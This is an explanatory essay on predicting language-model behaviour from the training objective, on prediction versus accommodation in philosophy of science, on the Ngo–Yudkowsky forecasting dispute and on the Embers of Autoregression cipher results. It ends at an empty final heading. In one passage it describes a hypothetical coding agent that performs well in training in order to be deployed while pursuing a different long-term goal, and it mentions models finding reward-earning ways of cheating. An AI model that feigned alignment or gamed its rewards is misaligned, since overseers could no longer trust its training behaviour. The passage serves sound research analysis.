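# Foresight and hindsight in predicting language models from their training objective

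## How a training objective yields predictions about a language model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Its developers train it instead of writing its behavior line by line. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights, until the model does well on some measurable task. The training objective is the quantity that these adjustments improve.

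People often predict how a language model will behave from its training objective, because developers generally publish at least an outline of the objective, while the trained network is very hard to interpret. For example, some argue that a model trained only to predict the next word cannot plan ahead, or that a model rewarded for human approval will flatter its users. These are objective-based predictions, which are claims about behavior inferred from the training objective and training data without inspecting the model's internals.

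### Next-word training and what comes after it

Training begins with pretraining on a very large body of text. The model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which is a word or piece of a word). *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "I wrote a", after which a good model gives "letter" or "book" a high probability and "waffle" a low one. Training then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable after the same opening. Internet text contains nearly every sort of writing, so this single task exercises many skills. Predicting what follows "In summary" gives practice in summarizing, and predicting what follows "17 + 34 =" gives practice in arithmetic. *RLP* (2025), which proposes adding a reward to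 pretraining, traces next-word prediction to Claude Shannon's 1951 work and describes it as still the dominant method.

The result is a base model, which only continues text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, warns that a base model "does not answer you." Given a question, it may well produce another, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

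Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually start by continuing next-word training on sample answers. In preference tuning, they then train the model on pairs of its own answers, with a judgment of which one people prefer. This judgment comes from a person or, more often, from a small neural network that has learned to predict human preferences. For tasks with checkable results, a program tests whether the sum is right or the code runs. The instruction-following version of Olmo 3, a family of open models, went through these stages in this order, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). Post-training uses much less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's pretraining at 5.93 trillion tokens and its post-training at 45 billion, less than 1% of the total.

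### Why log loss favors accurate probabilities

The pretraining objective is a penalty called log loss, or cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The penalty is zero if that probability was 1 and very large if it was close to 0. Training lowers the average penalty.

Suppose that some context turns up again and again in the training text, and that "yes" follows it 70% of the time and "no" the other 30%. Let q be the probability that the model gives to "yes", with the remainder on "no". The expected loss, in natural logarithms, is

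−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

| Probability on "yes" (q) | Loss when "yes" follows | Loss when "no" follows | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.389 |

A model that raises its prediction from 0.7 to 0.9 gains a little in the common case and loses a lot in the rare one. The expected loss is lowest at exactly q = 0.7, where its derivative is zero. Statisticians call such a penalty proper, meaning that a forecaster does best by reporting the probabilities she actually holds.

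Reinforcement learning, the usual tool of late post-training, maximizes a different quantity, the expected reward for a whole answer, so it yields a different prediction for the same question and facts. If a grader gives one point for the answer that turns out right and nothing otherwise, a model that answers "yes" with probability q earns 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) on average. That is 0.58 at q = 0.7 and 0.70 at q = 1, so the best policy is to answer "yes" every time. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) also consider the option of answering "I don't know". If that earns zero, as it does on nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, abstaining is never the best response, however unsure the model is.

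### From objective to behavior

Spelled out in full, an objective-based prediction takes five steps:

1. Name the objective.
2. Name the data on which training pursued it.
3. Ask what behavior would score well on that objective with that data.
4. Assume that training finds this behavior.
5. Assume that the behavior carries over to the situations in which people will use the model.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give a worked example and are unusually open about what they prove and what they assume. They study calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, on questions whose answers can be worded in many ways. They draw 50 answers to each question from the model, group them by meaning (so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one), and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If the model is calibrated, then among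 questions with 70% confidence, for example, the most common answer is right 70% of the time.

If the model is right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its log loss by shifting some probability away from every wording of its leading answer. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no shift of this kind would reduce its loss. It then assumes that pretraining makes all such improvements that are easy to learn, and that what holds for the pretraining text as a whole also holds for each set of test questions. It therefore predicts that base models will be calibrated wherever they can anticipate the meaning of their own answer before they begin to write it.

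Over 650 evaluations followed, on models from four families with between half a billion and 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated. Base models were poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, where the answer is hard to anticipate, as the theory allows. Many post-trained models were overconfident. This last result supports the theory less than it may seem to, because an argument from log loss does not apply to models further trained on other objectives, so well-calibrated post-trained models would not have refuted it.

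Any of the five steps can fail. Naming the objective is difficult because a finished assistant has been trained on several. McCoy and colleagues, whose "teleological approach" reasons from next-word prediction, set post-training aside because the next-word phase is much longer, and they conjecture that it does more to shape the model. It is longer, but length is a poor guide to influence on any particular behavior. When Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model, the version with preference tuning was badly calibrated, while the base model and the version trained only on sample answers did better. The balance between the phases can also change with model size. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share of computing to devote to reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a model of 50 million parameters to about 28%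 at 680 million, though these models are tiny and the trend may not hold at commercial sizes.

The training data can be just as hard to determine. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and lists broad types such as software code and prose. OpenAI describes the sources for GPT-5.5 in similarly general terms. A researcher whose prediction depends on how often a phrase occurs in such a model's training text has to estimate that frequency from a public collection of web pages.

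More than one kind of system can usually score well on a training objective. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, imagines an agent that earns reward only by reaching a goal, where the goal is the only red object around. Training that favors reward then favors reaching the goal and reaching red things equally. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, describe a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for getting high ratings from a learned judge. At least three kinds of system could earn the highest reward: one that aims at reward, one that has a different long-term goal and performs well in order to be deployed, and one that relies on a collection of habits, each suited to part of the training.

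Even where one behavior clearly scores best, training may not produce it. The model's design can rule it out. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", which doesn't indicate whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. Across this sentence and its counterpart beginning with "He", the model errs at least half the time. Reinforcement learning is also limited because it can strengthen only behavior the model tries. Mallen and Shlegeris think it likely that many current models finish training without certain ways of cheating that would have earned reward, because they never tried them.

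Predicting that the behavior will carry over to new situations requires a further assumption, which evidence from training cannot settle. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, argues that systems with nearly identical behavior in training may act very differently once deployed. A system that aims at reward would look for new ways to get it when they became available, while one with a set of habits tuned to the training tasks probably would not.

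Several of these failures come from confusing what training selects for with what the trained system does. Training gives a network habits, and the network acts on those habits when it is used. It need not represent the objective, let alone pursue it. Turner points to evolution, which selected animals for passing on their genes but did not make them care about doing so. His essay is about reward, though he extends the lesson to loss. He allows that some trained systems could still pursue their objective. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that training on varied tasks may favor a general aim such as reward, because a habit that fits one task is little help on the next. They leave open which kind of system will result.

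### Comparative, presence and absence claims

How easily a prediction can be proved wrong depends on its form. It can be a comparative claim (X is harder than Y for language models), a presence claim (a model will do X), or an absence claim (a model cannot do X).

McCoy and colleagues claim only that task X is harder than task Y for a model. To test this, they need only treat the two tasks alike, so a plain prompt is enough, even if a more elaborate one would raise both scores. They add that any setting in which the predicted difference appears supports their view, even if the model does both tasks perfectly in another setting. This is a fair reading of "harder", but it makes the claim difficult to refute unless its author also states where the difference should appear.

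Predictions that a model will show some behavior are best when they include a quantity and a condition. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Without figures, the prediction that a model "will make things up" is almost certain to be right, because one invented birthday would confirm it.

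An absence claim is the boldest of the three, because one success refutes it and supporting it would require showing failure under every reasonable prompt. It also has to specify which system it covers. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that current models are next-word predictors but denies that this objective sets the limits of a deployed product, which may call tools and feed the results back into its next predictions. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) objects to the word "just". By the same reduction, one could call the model a mere number cruncher, and nobody would think that this description settled what it can do.

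### The case for the method and the case against

Reasoning from the objective takes little effort and requires no access to the weights, which outsiders lack for most commercial models. A single argument also covers every model trained in the same way. There is some evidence that the objective and data have a large influence across different designs. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes four models of different sizes and architectures, all pretrained with the same recipe on the same 22 trillion tokens, whose normalized loss curves were nearly identical. An objective defined one word at a time can also shape longer passages. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that minimizing next-word loss can yield longer stretches of text that a checker of limited size cannot reliably tell from the training text. The method can also guide the choice of tests. Tests written for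 people probe human weaknesses, and McCoy and colleagues argue that analyzing the training task reveals weaknesses that nobody would otherwise think to check.

The main objection is that many different trained models are compatible with the same training objective. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu et al., 2022) demonstrated this with models trained to fill in hidden words. Models with the same pretraining loss, but different sizes or training procedures, performed differently when the researchers adapted them to later tasks. These were not next-word models, and the differences appeared only after further training, but the result is still evidence against inferring a model's abilities from its loss. Another objection is that analysts have to think of a question before the method can answer it. They may never think to ask about in-context learning, in which a model picks up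 a task from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights.

A subtler difficulty is that a person who already knows how a model behaves can usually find a route from the objective to that behavior, because several steps are open to choice (which objective to stress, which behavior to count as scoring well, how far to expect it to carry over). In the calibration study, Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions are not entirely new. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart that OpenAI published in 2023, in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. The study's derivation may be sound, but part of the pattern it explains was public two years earlier. A plausible derivation therefore cannot show by itself that the method predicts anything. Showing that requires checking what people wrote and when, and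 how often such reasoning was right before the results were known.

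## What an early date adds to a prediction

Two researchers could publish the same explanation, word for word, of why a language model's confidence matches its accuracy, one in 2019 and the other in 2025, two years after the measurements came out. The first would impress most readers more, but it is hard to say what she did better, because the explanation follows from its premises equally well in either year. Philosophers of science have argued about cases like this since the 1840s.

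### Foresight, retrodiction and accommodation

The researcher of 2019 showed foresight, which means putting a prediction on record before its author could have known the outcome. The researcher of 2025 may have practiced either retrodiction or accommodation. Retrodiction means deriving a known result from a theory that nobody adjusted to produce it. Accommodation means adjusting a theory, or choosing among its interpretations, to fit a known result. Her text alone may not show which she did, because it could look the same either way.

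An analyst who already knows how a model behaves fits an objective-based prediction to that behavior by choosing which interpretation of the objective to emphasize, since such predictions seldom contain an equation to adjust. She emphasizes log loss if the model is well calibrated, and human approval if it flatters users.

A harder case is a result that the field knows but the theorist does not. Suppose the measurements have been in print for two years, and a theorist who has never heard of them derives what they show. This is a good example of retrodiction. It isn't foresight, because she could have looked the answer up, and it isn't accommodation, because she couldn't have fitted her theory to a result she didn't know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a more generous standard, which the philosopher Gardner discussed in 1982: a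 result is novel if the theorist did not know it when she formed her theory. Her knowledge matters because a theorist who knows a result may tailor her theory to it without noticing.

By that standard, the theorist who had not heard of the result deserves as much credit as a forecaster. But outsiders cannot check what she had heard, and she may even have absorbed the result indirectly, from a colleague who had changed his own theory because of it. Outsiders can verify a publication date, so foresight is defined by what the author could have known.

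Conversely, a theorist sometimes knows something that the field does not. In a 2021 conversation with fellow AI researcher Yudkowsky, Ngo recalled that their colleague Paul Christiano was optimistic about language when Ngo visited OpenAI in the summer of 2018, some months before the company announced GPT-2. Ngo added that he didn't know how advanced the internal work on GPT-2 was by then. If it was well advanced, Christiano's optimism may have partly reflected results he already knew about. When a theorist works where the experiments are run, a date before publication doesn't show that the prediction came before the results.

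### The problem of old evidence

Bayesians treat a person's confidence in a theory as a probability, which evidence raises or lowers. Evidence E supports theory T if P(T | E), the probability of T given E, is higher than P(T). In 1980 Clark Glymour pointed out that this seems to go wrong when E is old news. A person who already knows E gives it a probability of 1, and then

P(T | E) = P(T and E) / P(E) = P(T)

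So E cannot support T at all. Garber, who set out to answer this challenge, describes it as an argument that the Bayesian account fails at what people thought it did best.

The standard example is the orbit of Mercury, which turns slowly in a way that Newton's theory could not fully explain. Astronomers had known this for decades when Einstein found that general relativity accounted for the discrepancy, which he had not used to build the theory. Taken literally, Glymour's equation implies that Mercury's orbit does not support general relativity, a conclusion almost nobody accepts.

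Glymour suggested one solution, which Garber developed: Einstein did learn something new, namely that his theory entailed the orbit. Colin Howson proposed in 1984 to calculate with the probabilities a person would have held if she had not known E. Jefferys (2007), in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, maintains that Glymour's argument contains an elementary error.

The most useful approach to judging claims about language models is Howson's, which is to work out what the theory would have led someone to expect if she had not seen the result. Hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable a known outcome was, makes this difficult to do honestly for anyone who has seen the result.

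### How much a success is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an outcome supports one theory over a rival. It is the probability of the outcome under the theory divided by its probability under the rival. Multiplying the earlier odds between the two theories by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose a theory gave an outcome a probability of 0.8 and its rival gave it 0.2. If the outcome occurs, the odds of the theory against its rival rise by a factor of 4. A reader who thought the two equally likely should now put the theory at 80%, and a reader who started at 20% should move to 50%.

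A more flexible theory can be read to fit any of the experiment's four possible outcomes. There is no reason to favor one reading over another, so the theory gives each outcome a probability of about 0.25 and gains a factor of only 0.25 / 0.2 = 1.25.

| Theory | Probability it gave the outcome | Probability the rival gave | Factor gained | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed to this outcome | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 80% |
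| Able to fit any of four outcomes | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 56% |
| Committed, but the rival agreed | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 50% |

Once she knows the outcome, a proponent of the flexible theory may settle on the reading that fits, which gives the outcome a probability of 1. Compared with the rival's 0.2, this seems to favor her theory by a factor of 5. But before the experiment, that reading held only a quarter of the theory's probability, so the correct factor is a quarter of 5, or 1.25. She has overstated her evidence fourfold by ignoring the other three readings.

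### The case against caring about dates

The committed theory gains its factor of 4 whether the experiment came before or after it, because the arithmetic doesn't include dates. John Stuart Mill argued in 1843 that fulfilled predictions impress the ignorant but should not much impress scientists. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". On his account, someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some independent reason for it. The support comes from that reason, so a lucky guess gains nothing from coming first.

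Howson added examples in which a theory built entirely from the data is well supported by them. In one, someone draws many tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and infers that the share of black tickets in the urn is close to the share in the sample. This hypothesis is pure accommodation, but the inference is statistically sound. In a simpler example from Deborah Mayo, someone adds up a class's test scores, divides by the number of students, and proposes that the result is the class average. This hypothesis also comes from the data, but they support it because it would not fit them if it were false.

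John Worrall holds a similar view. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* he argues that confirmation depends on whether the theorist needed the result to build the theory, not on which came first. For example, the idea that light is a wave does not specify the wavelength of sodium light, but a physicist can calculate it by shining sodium light through two slits and measuring the bright and dark bands. The completed theory then fits the bands perfectly. Because the bands were used to set the wavelength, this fit supports the theory only if there is independent reason to think that light is a wave. If the same wavelength also gives the right pattern for a single slit, that result supports the theory without that condition.

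These arguments refute the idea that an early date has value in itself. The best reply is to concede this and point out how much a judge would need to know. She can compute the factor of 1.25 only if she knows that there were four readings, and a published explanation normally contains just one.

### What the date is a sign of

Patrick Maher's thought experiment from 1988 shows how much we can learn from the date of a prediction when we can't see the reasoning behind it. A man watches 99 tosses of a coin, which look random, recites the results, and predicts that toss 100 will be heads. Another man writes down all 100 results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Both predict heads for toss 100, but only the second man's prediction is worth taking seriously. Even if the chance that he had a reliable method was only one in a billion billion beforehand, the chance of guessing 99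 tosses correctly is about one in 600 billion billion billion, so a method is still more than 600 billion times as likely as luck.

Marc Lange (2001) changed one detail of the example, making the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. The two men then seem about equally credible when both say that tails comes next. Anyone can now see the pattern, so the early date is no longer evidence of a hidden method.

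Roger White (2003) compares the theorist to an archer. If she picked a theory that implies the data, either she designed it to do so or her way of choosing theories was reliably aimed at the truth. The theory's success is evidence of good aim only if she did not design it to fit the data. White thinks prediction would keep this advantage even if the person judging the theory knew everything the scientific community knew. Even fully informed people may be unable to tell how reliable a line of reasoning is, so they can still learn about its reliability from its successes.

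In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. Real data contain random error, and a theory with enough adjustable parameters will fit the errors along with the pattern, which makes it worse at predicting new data. Hirotugu Akaike's correction for this is to subtract the number of adjustable parameters from the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a model gives to the data. A curve with two parameters and a log-probability of −20 scores −22. A curve with eight parameters might fit better, at −17, but it scores −25 and should predict worse.

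Hitchcock and Sober see no further use in asking who predicted what when both theories are known and anyone can compute these scores. The date helps when the judge doesn't know the theories or how they were developed. With arguments from a training objective, she is usually in that position even after reading them, because they are made in words and nobody knows how to count the adjustable parameters in "the model will do whatever lowers its loss". Authors are poorly placed to count them too. Peter Lipton argued that a scientist who has stretched a theory to cover a result may sincerely find the stretch natural, while her colleagues can see that it is not.

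An early date is therefore a sign that the author did not choose her theory, or her reading of it, after seeing the result. The numerical example shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose a reader meets the explanation after the result is known and cannot tell whether the theory was committed, giving the result a probability of 0.8, or flexible, giving it 0.25. If she thinks the two equally likely, the average probability is 0.525, and the theory gains a factor of about 2.6. A dated forecast of 0.8 would have removed the doubt, and the theory would have gained the full factor of 4. The date does not help in this way when the forecast was vague or everyone else expected the same result.

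An early date can even be a slight disadvantage. Finnur Dellsén has argued that accommodated data are less likely than predicted data to be manipulated or fabricated. A researcher who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to find it.

### When a retrodiction deserves full credit

Planets sometimes appear to stop and move backward across the sky. The Ptolemaic system reproduced this motion by adding smaller circles to the planets' paths and adjusting them. If the earth is a planet that overtakes some planets and is overtaken by others, as Copernicus held, the backward motion follows without any such adjustment. Worrall counts it as a prediction of the Copernican theory, although astronomers had known about it since ancient times.

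A retrodiction deserves as much credit as foresight when no step in the reasoning could have been chosen to fit the result, and when a different result would have counted against the theory. The derivation of calibration from log loss partly meets this standard. The mathematics is decades older than large language models, so nobody shaped it to fit OpenAI's 2023 chart of GPT-4's calibration. But the assumptions about what pretraining finds and what carries over could have been chosen to fit the chart. A researcher could check them by giving the premises to someone who had not seen the chart and asking what result she would expect.

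Historians disagree about whether scientists in fact reward early dates. Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, found little support for the standard story that Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table persuaded chemists because he had predicted three unknown elements, gallium, scandium and germanium. The historian Stephen Brush thinks the predictions did help Mendeleev, though in several other episodes he found that predicting a fact in advance made no difference.

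### The dispute over advance predictions in AI theory

Nobody has yet built very advanced AI, so supporters of theories about it often point to how well those theories explain familiar facts. In 2021 Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether explaining familiar facts is enough. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default. Part of his case rests on expected utility theory, in which an agent weighs outcomes by how much it wants them and how likely they are. Ngo asked him for successful predictions made with the theory as evidence for it.

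Yudkowsky answered that there tend not to be many, because people have already made shallower predictions of the same things. He compared the theory to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans will enjoy sex. This impresses nobody because everyone already knew it, although he thinks no other theory of the mind specifically predicts it rather than, say, a desire to roll down hills.

The likelihood ratio shows where the two men disagree. It enormously favors the evolutionary prediction over a theory that allowed any desire, but it doesn't favor it over common sense, which predicts the same thing. Ngo wanted to know whether to trust expected utility theory where common sense is no guide, so a success that common sense shares does little to answer that.

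Yudkowsky then offered an advance prediction that a large network trained until it solves many new kinds of problem will tend to put weights on outcomes and on the paths to them, and to divide its resources accordingly. Ngo replied that he had asked for successful predictions. Yudkowsky said that the theory makes the same sort of claims about things people can check now as about things they cannot, and Ngo objected that any theory can do that. Yudkowsky responded that this is true only when someone derives the theory's predictions invalidly. Ngo answered that whether the derivations were valid was the point in dispute.

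Ngo has the stronger argument on this central point. Mercury's orbit could count as evidence for relativity because any competent physicist could repeat the calculation. No comparable calculation leads from expected utility theory to the behavior of a trained network. Ngo later explained that he wanted some way to tell a precise concept from an evocative metaphor, and advance predictions are one of the few tests available to people who cannot follow the derivation. Yudkowsky replied that expected utility belongs with probability theory or calculus, which nobody expects to lead to the discovery of planets, and that the proper question is whether real systems resemble the abstraction. But that is a factual question about trained networks, so people can record their predictions about it in advance.

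Yudkowsky argued, fairly, that natural selection and human beings are the only two major examples of general optimization so far, and that a person who refuses to theorize about them will end up relying on an unstated theory. He compared himself to a man lost in a forest who guesses which way is north but walks less confidently than he would with a map.

In another conversation that year, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had predicted, in about 2008 to 2015, what AI would be able to do before it reached general intelligence. Yudkowsky replied, "not especially that come to mind?" and added that his model gave him no particular reason to know such things. He credited Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI and now heads Anthropic, with something like an advance prediction of what GPT-3 could do.

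Yudkowsky also conceded that his earlier arguments had missed something. In 2008 he had been debating how AI might become powerful by improving itself, but deep learning later produced powerful systems in a duller way, by using far more computing. He called his case "a correct argument about the wrong subject matter". Ngo replied that the argument was incorrect because it relied on an unstated assumption that nothing else would make its subject less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed that it is better to state such assumptions.

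Christiano, who had by then left OpenAI, wanted Yudkowsky to put real predictions on the record, so that in five years they would not both claim that events, in hindsight, looked like evidence for their own view. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano also needed to have said in advance that GPT-3 would not surprise him. After the event, somebody can always draw a straight line through a graph, because by then they know which graph to draw. This is the overfitting objection again, and it applies to anyone who forecasts by extending trends.

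They then argued about how much credit a permissive view should lose when nothing surprising happens. Yudkowsky held that trends might continue or might break. Christiano proposed taking five possible shocks, each of which Yudkowsky thought 20% likely and Christiano thought 5% likely, and giving Christiano some credit if none occurred. In that case the likelihood ratio would favor Christiano by (0.95 / 0.80)⁵, or about 2.4. If exactly one occurred, it would favor Yudkowsky by about 2. An uneventful year does not refute a view that allows almost anything, but that view loses credit relative to one that predicted such a year. Christiano also complained that someone who keeps offering guesses will look worse later than someone who only says that he would not be surprised.

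Yudkowsky replied that a long run of correct predictions can take little foresight. Skeptics who say every year that some feat is more than five years away will be right for a while, and many keep saying it until two years before the feat happens. He said he wasn't accusing Christiano of this, but asked how far ahead Christiano could reliably rule things out.

Yudkowsky and Christiano did each give a probability for one event in their argument. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that by the end of 2025 an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano started below 4%, worked through ten years of the contest's old papers, and moved to about 8%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores. This result favors Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of at least 2 over Christiano's revised figure, or 4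 over his first one.

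## Probability effects in language models: predictions stated and then tested

Rot-13 is a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The rule is the same whatever the message, so a person who can decode one sentence can decode any other. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models' accuracy would instead depend on the message. They reported that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary English sentence, but only 13% when it was a jumble of words.

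In the title "Embers of Autoregression", autoregression means next-word prediction, and the embers are its traces in tasks that seem unrelated to it. The preprint appeared in September 2023 and covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The journal version followed in October 2024 and added three more models, so some of the results came after the prediction was published.

### From Bayes' rule to three predictions

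The derivation treats a language model as looking for the most probable output given its input. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

P(input) is the same for every candidate answer, so the most probable output is the one that maximizes P(input | output) × P(output). The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well an answer accounts for the input. The second, the prior, is the probability of that answer as text, regardless of the input.

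Only one message could have produced a given line of rot-13, so every other candidate has a likelihood of zero and the prior should make no difference. But a neural network's estimates are rarely exact. If the network gives some wrong candidates a small likelihood, the prior can determine whether it picks one of them or the right message.

One of the test messages decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", but GPT-4 answered "own" instead of "owl". To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a model assigns a likelihood of 0.9 to "owl" and 0.01 to "own", and that "own" is a thousand times as probable in that position. The products then favor "own" by about 11 to 1, and the model would answer correctly only if its likelihood for "own" were below 0.0009. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained on this problem should tend to make the errors this multiplication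 would produce, not that a model carries it out.

The first prediction from the training objective is that models should be more accurate when the right answer is probable text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability. They should also do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity, because their training included more examples of the common tasks.

The third prediction is that the probability of the input should also matter, but less than that of the output. An improbable input hurts performance only when the model needs experience with that particular input, as when someone asks for a person's birthday. For many other tasks, networks can generalize to inputs they have never seen. An improbable output hurts performance in the same cases and also whenever the model is unsure of the answer, which is nearly always. This is the riskiest of the three predictions,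 because the common-sense idea that unusual text is harder for a language model gives no reason to expect a difference between reading it and writing it.

### How the tests worked

The researchers chose 11 tasks, most of which a short computer program could solve. The tasks included decoding ciphers and Pig Latin, reversing a list of words, forming acronyms, counting, sorting and applying a formula to a number. They had to be hard enough for the models to make mistakes, so that the researchers could look for patterns in the errors.

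For tasks involving sentences, the researchers took 100 sentences from Global Voices, a news service. They made a less probable set by having another model replace some words with unlikely but grammatical ones, then shuffled the words in those sentences to make a third, even less probable set. In the third set, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The researchers estimated probabilities with GPT-2, an older model. For the rot-13 test, they used these estimates to confirm that the coded messages were about equally probable in all three sets, so the sets differed mainly in the probability of the answer.

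Most conditions had 100 examples. The acronym task had 1,000 per condition, and the counting task had 30 for each number from 1 to 100. The prompts described the task and included one worked example where the description might be unclear. To estimate how common a task was, the researchers searched C4, a public collection of web pages.

### What GPT-4 got right and wrong

| What varied | Task | Accuracy, probable or common case | Accuracy, improbable or rare case |
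|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Output | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Output | Decoding Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Output | Swapping each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Output | Forming an acronym | 76% | 67% |
| Task | Decoding a shift of 13, or of 2 | 51% | 2% |
| Task | Joining first letters, or second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Task | Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, or using a similar formula | 33% | 0% |
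| Task | Sorting alphabetically, or in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Input | Encoding rot-13 | 21% | 11% |
| Input | Giving a public figure's birthday | 99% | 23% |

Of the 25 possible shift ciphers, web pages mention shifts of 1, 3 and 13 most often, because 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13. GPT-4 scored 82% on a shift of 1 and 76% on a shift of 3, but under 3% on each of the 22 less common shifts. Counting back two letters is no harder than counting back three, so the rule's complexity doesn't explain these scores. Rot-13 has the advantage that moving 13 letters the wrong way gives the same result, but this isn't true of shifts of 1 and 3.

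The researchers also had GPT-4 sort numbers in ascending and descending order, two tasks for which the theory predicts little difference in accuracy because the web pages mention both orders about equally often. Alphabetical order, by contrast, is about 150 times as common as reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4 sorted numbers with 82% accuracy in one direction and 80% in the other. This comparison is a useful test because a large gap between the two scores would have counted against the theory.

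Jumbled sentences might be hard for reasons other than their low probability, so a narrower test gives the best evidence for the proposed mechanism. The researchers changed one word in an ordinary sentence to a similar but unlikely one, so that names were "chanted" for security reasons instead of "changed". The theory predicts that a model will fail by giving the ordinary sentence. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one.

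The results also supported the riskiest prediction. Encoding and decoding rot-13 are the same operation, but encoding produces gibberish while decoding produces English. If anything, encoding should be easier for ciphers, because people usually recite the alphabet forward. With ordinary sentences, GPT-4 decoded 51% correctly and encoded 21%. The corresponding scores for reversing lists of words were 97% and 86%.

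### Failures, floors and surprises

Input probability had no significant effect on GPT-4 in reversal, Pig Latin or acronyms. McCoy and colleagues count this as support for their theory, since they had predicted only that input probability would sometimes matter. Almost any mixture of results would fit that prediction, so only the comparison with output probability could count against the theory here.

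In counting, two of the four tests of input probability found a significant effect opposite to the prediction. GPT-4, for example, was slightly better at counting emojis than letters, although McCoy and colleagues had chosen emojis as the improbable case. Both reversals were small, and the researchers say they can't explain them.

It is also unclear why GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on 13, which is by far the most common shift in C4. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training text might differ from C4, perhaps with more pages explaining ciphers and fewer forum posts. This may be true, but outsiders cannot check it, and the same explanation could be used to defend the theory against almost any mismatch between frequency and accuracy.

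On some tasks, models scored at or near zero in both of the conditions being compared, so those results are not evidence for or against the theory. Gemini 1.0, one of the models in the journal version, decoded no rot-13 messages, whether the answers were probable or not. GPT-3.5 scored close to zero when encoding with both common and rare ciphers. McCoy and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on two smaller models, OLMo and Llama 2, which scored 0% on most tasks.

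The content of GPT-4's errors was also partly a surprise. With a shift of 10, it sometimes produced a famous quotation instead of the message, such as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. This fits the theory well, because a model with almost no information about the likelihood would fall back on the prior. With a shift of 2, however, GPT-4 wrote "decryption" where the answer was "decision". "Decryption" is the less common word, so its general frequency can't explain the mistake. The researchers attributed it to the instructions, which mentioned ciphers.

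Later work on base models makes this error less puzzling. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that 35 base models assigned to unlikely events and impossible ones. In the hardest version, the impossible sentence contained a word related to its topic and the possible one did not. No model did better than chance at assigning the possible sentence a higher probability, and many did worse. For instance, the models tended to assign a higher probability to a car being given a parking ticket by "the brake" than by "the explorer". If related words gain probability so easily, mentioning ciphers in a prompt could well make "decryption" more probable in the answer.

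A forecaster has to consider the probability of an answer in its whole context, including the prompt, and can't rely on her own sense of what is plausible. McCoy and colleagues measured probability with GPT-2 instead, but people who make such predictions informally usually guess.

### How much was foresight?

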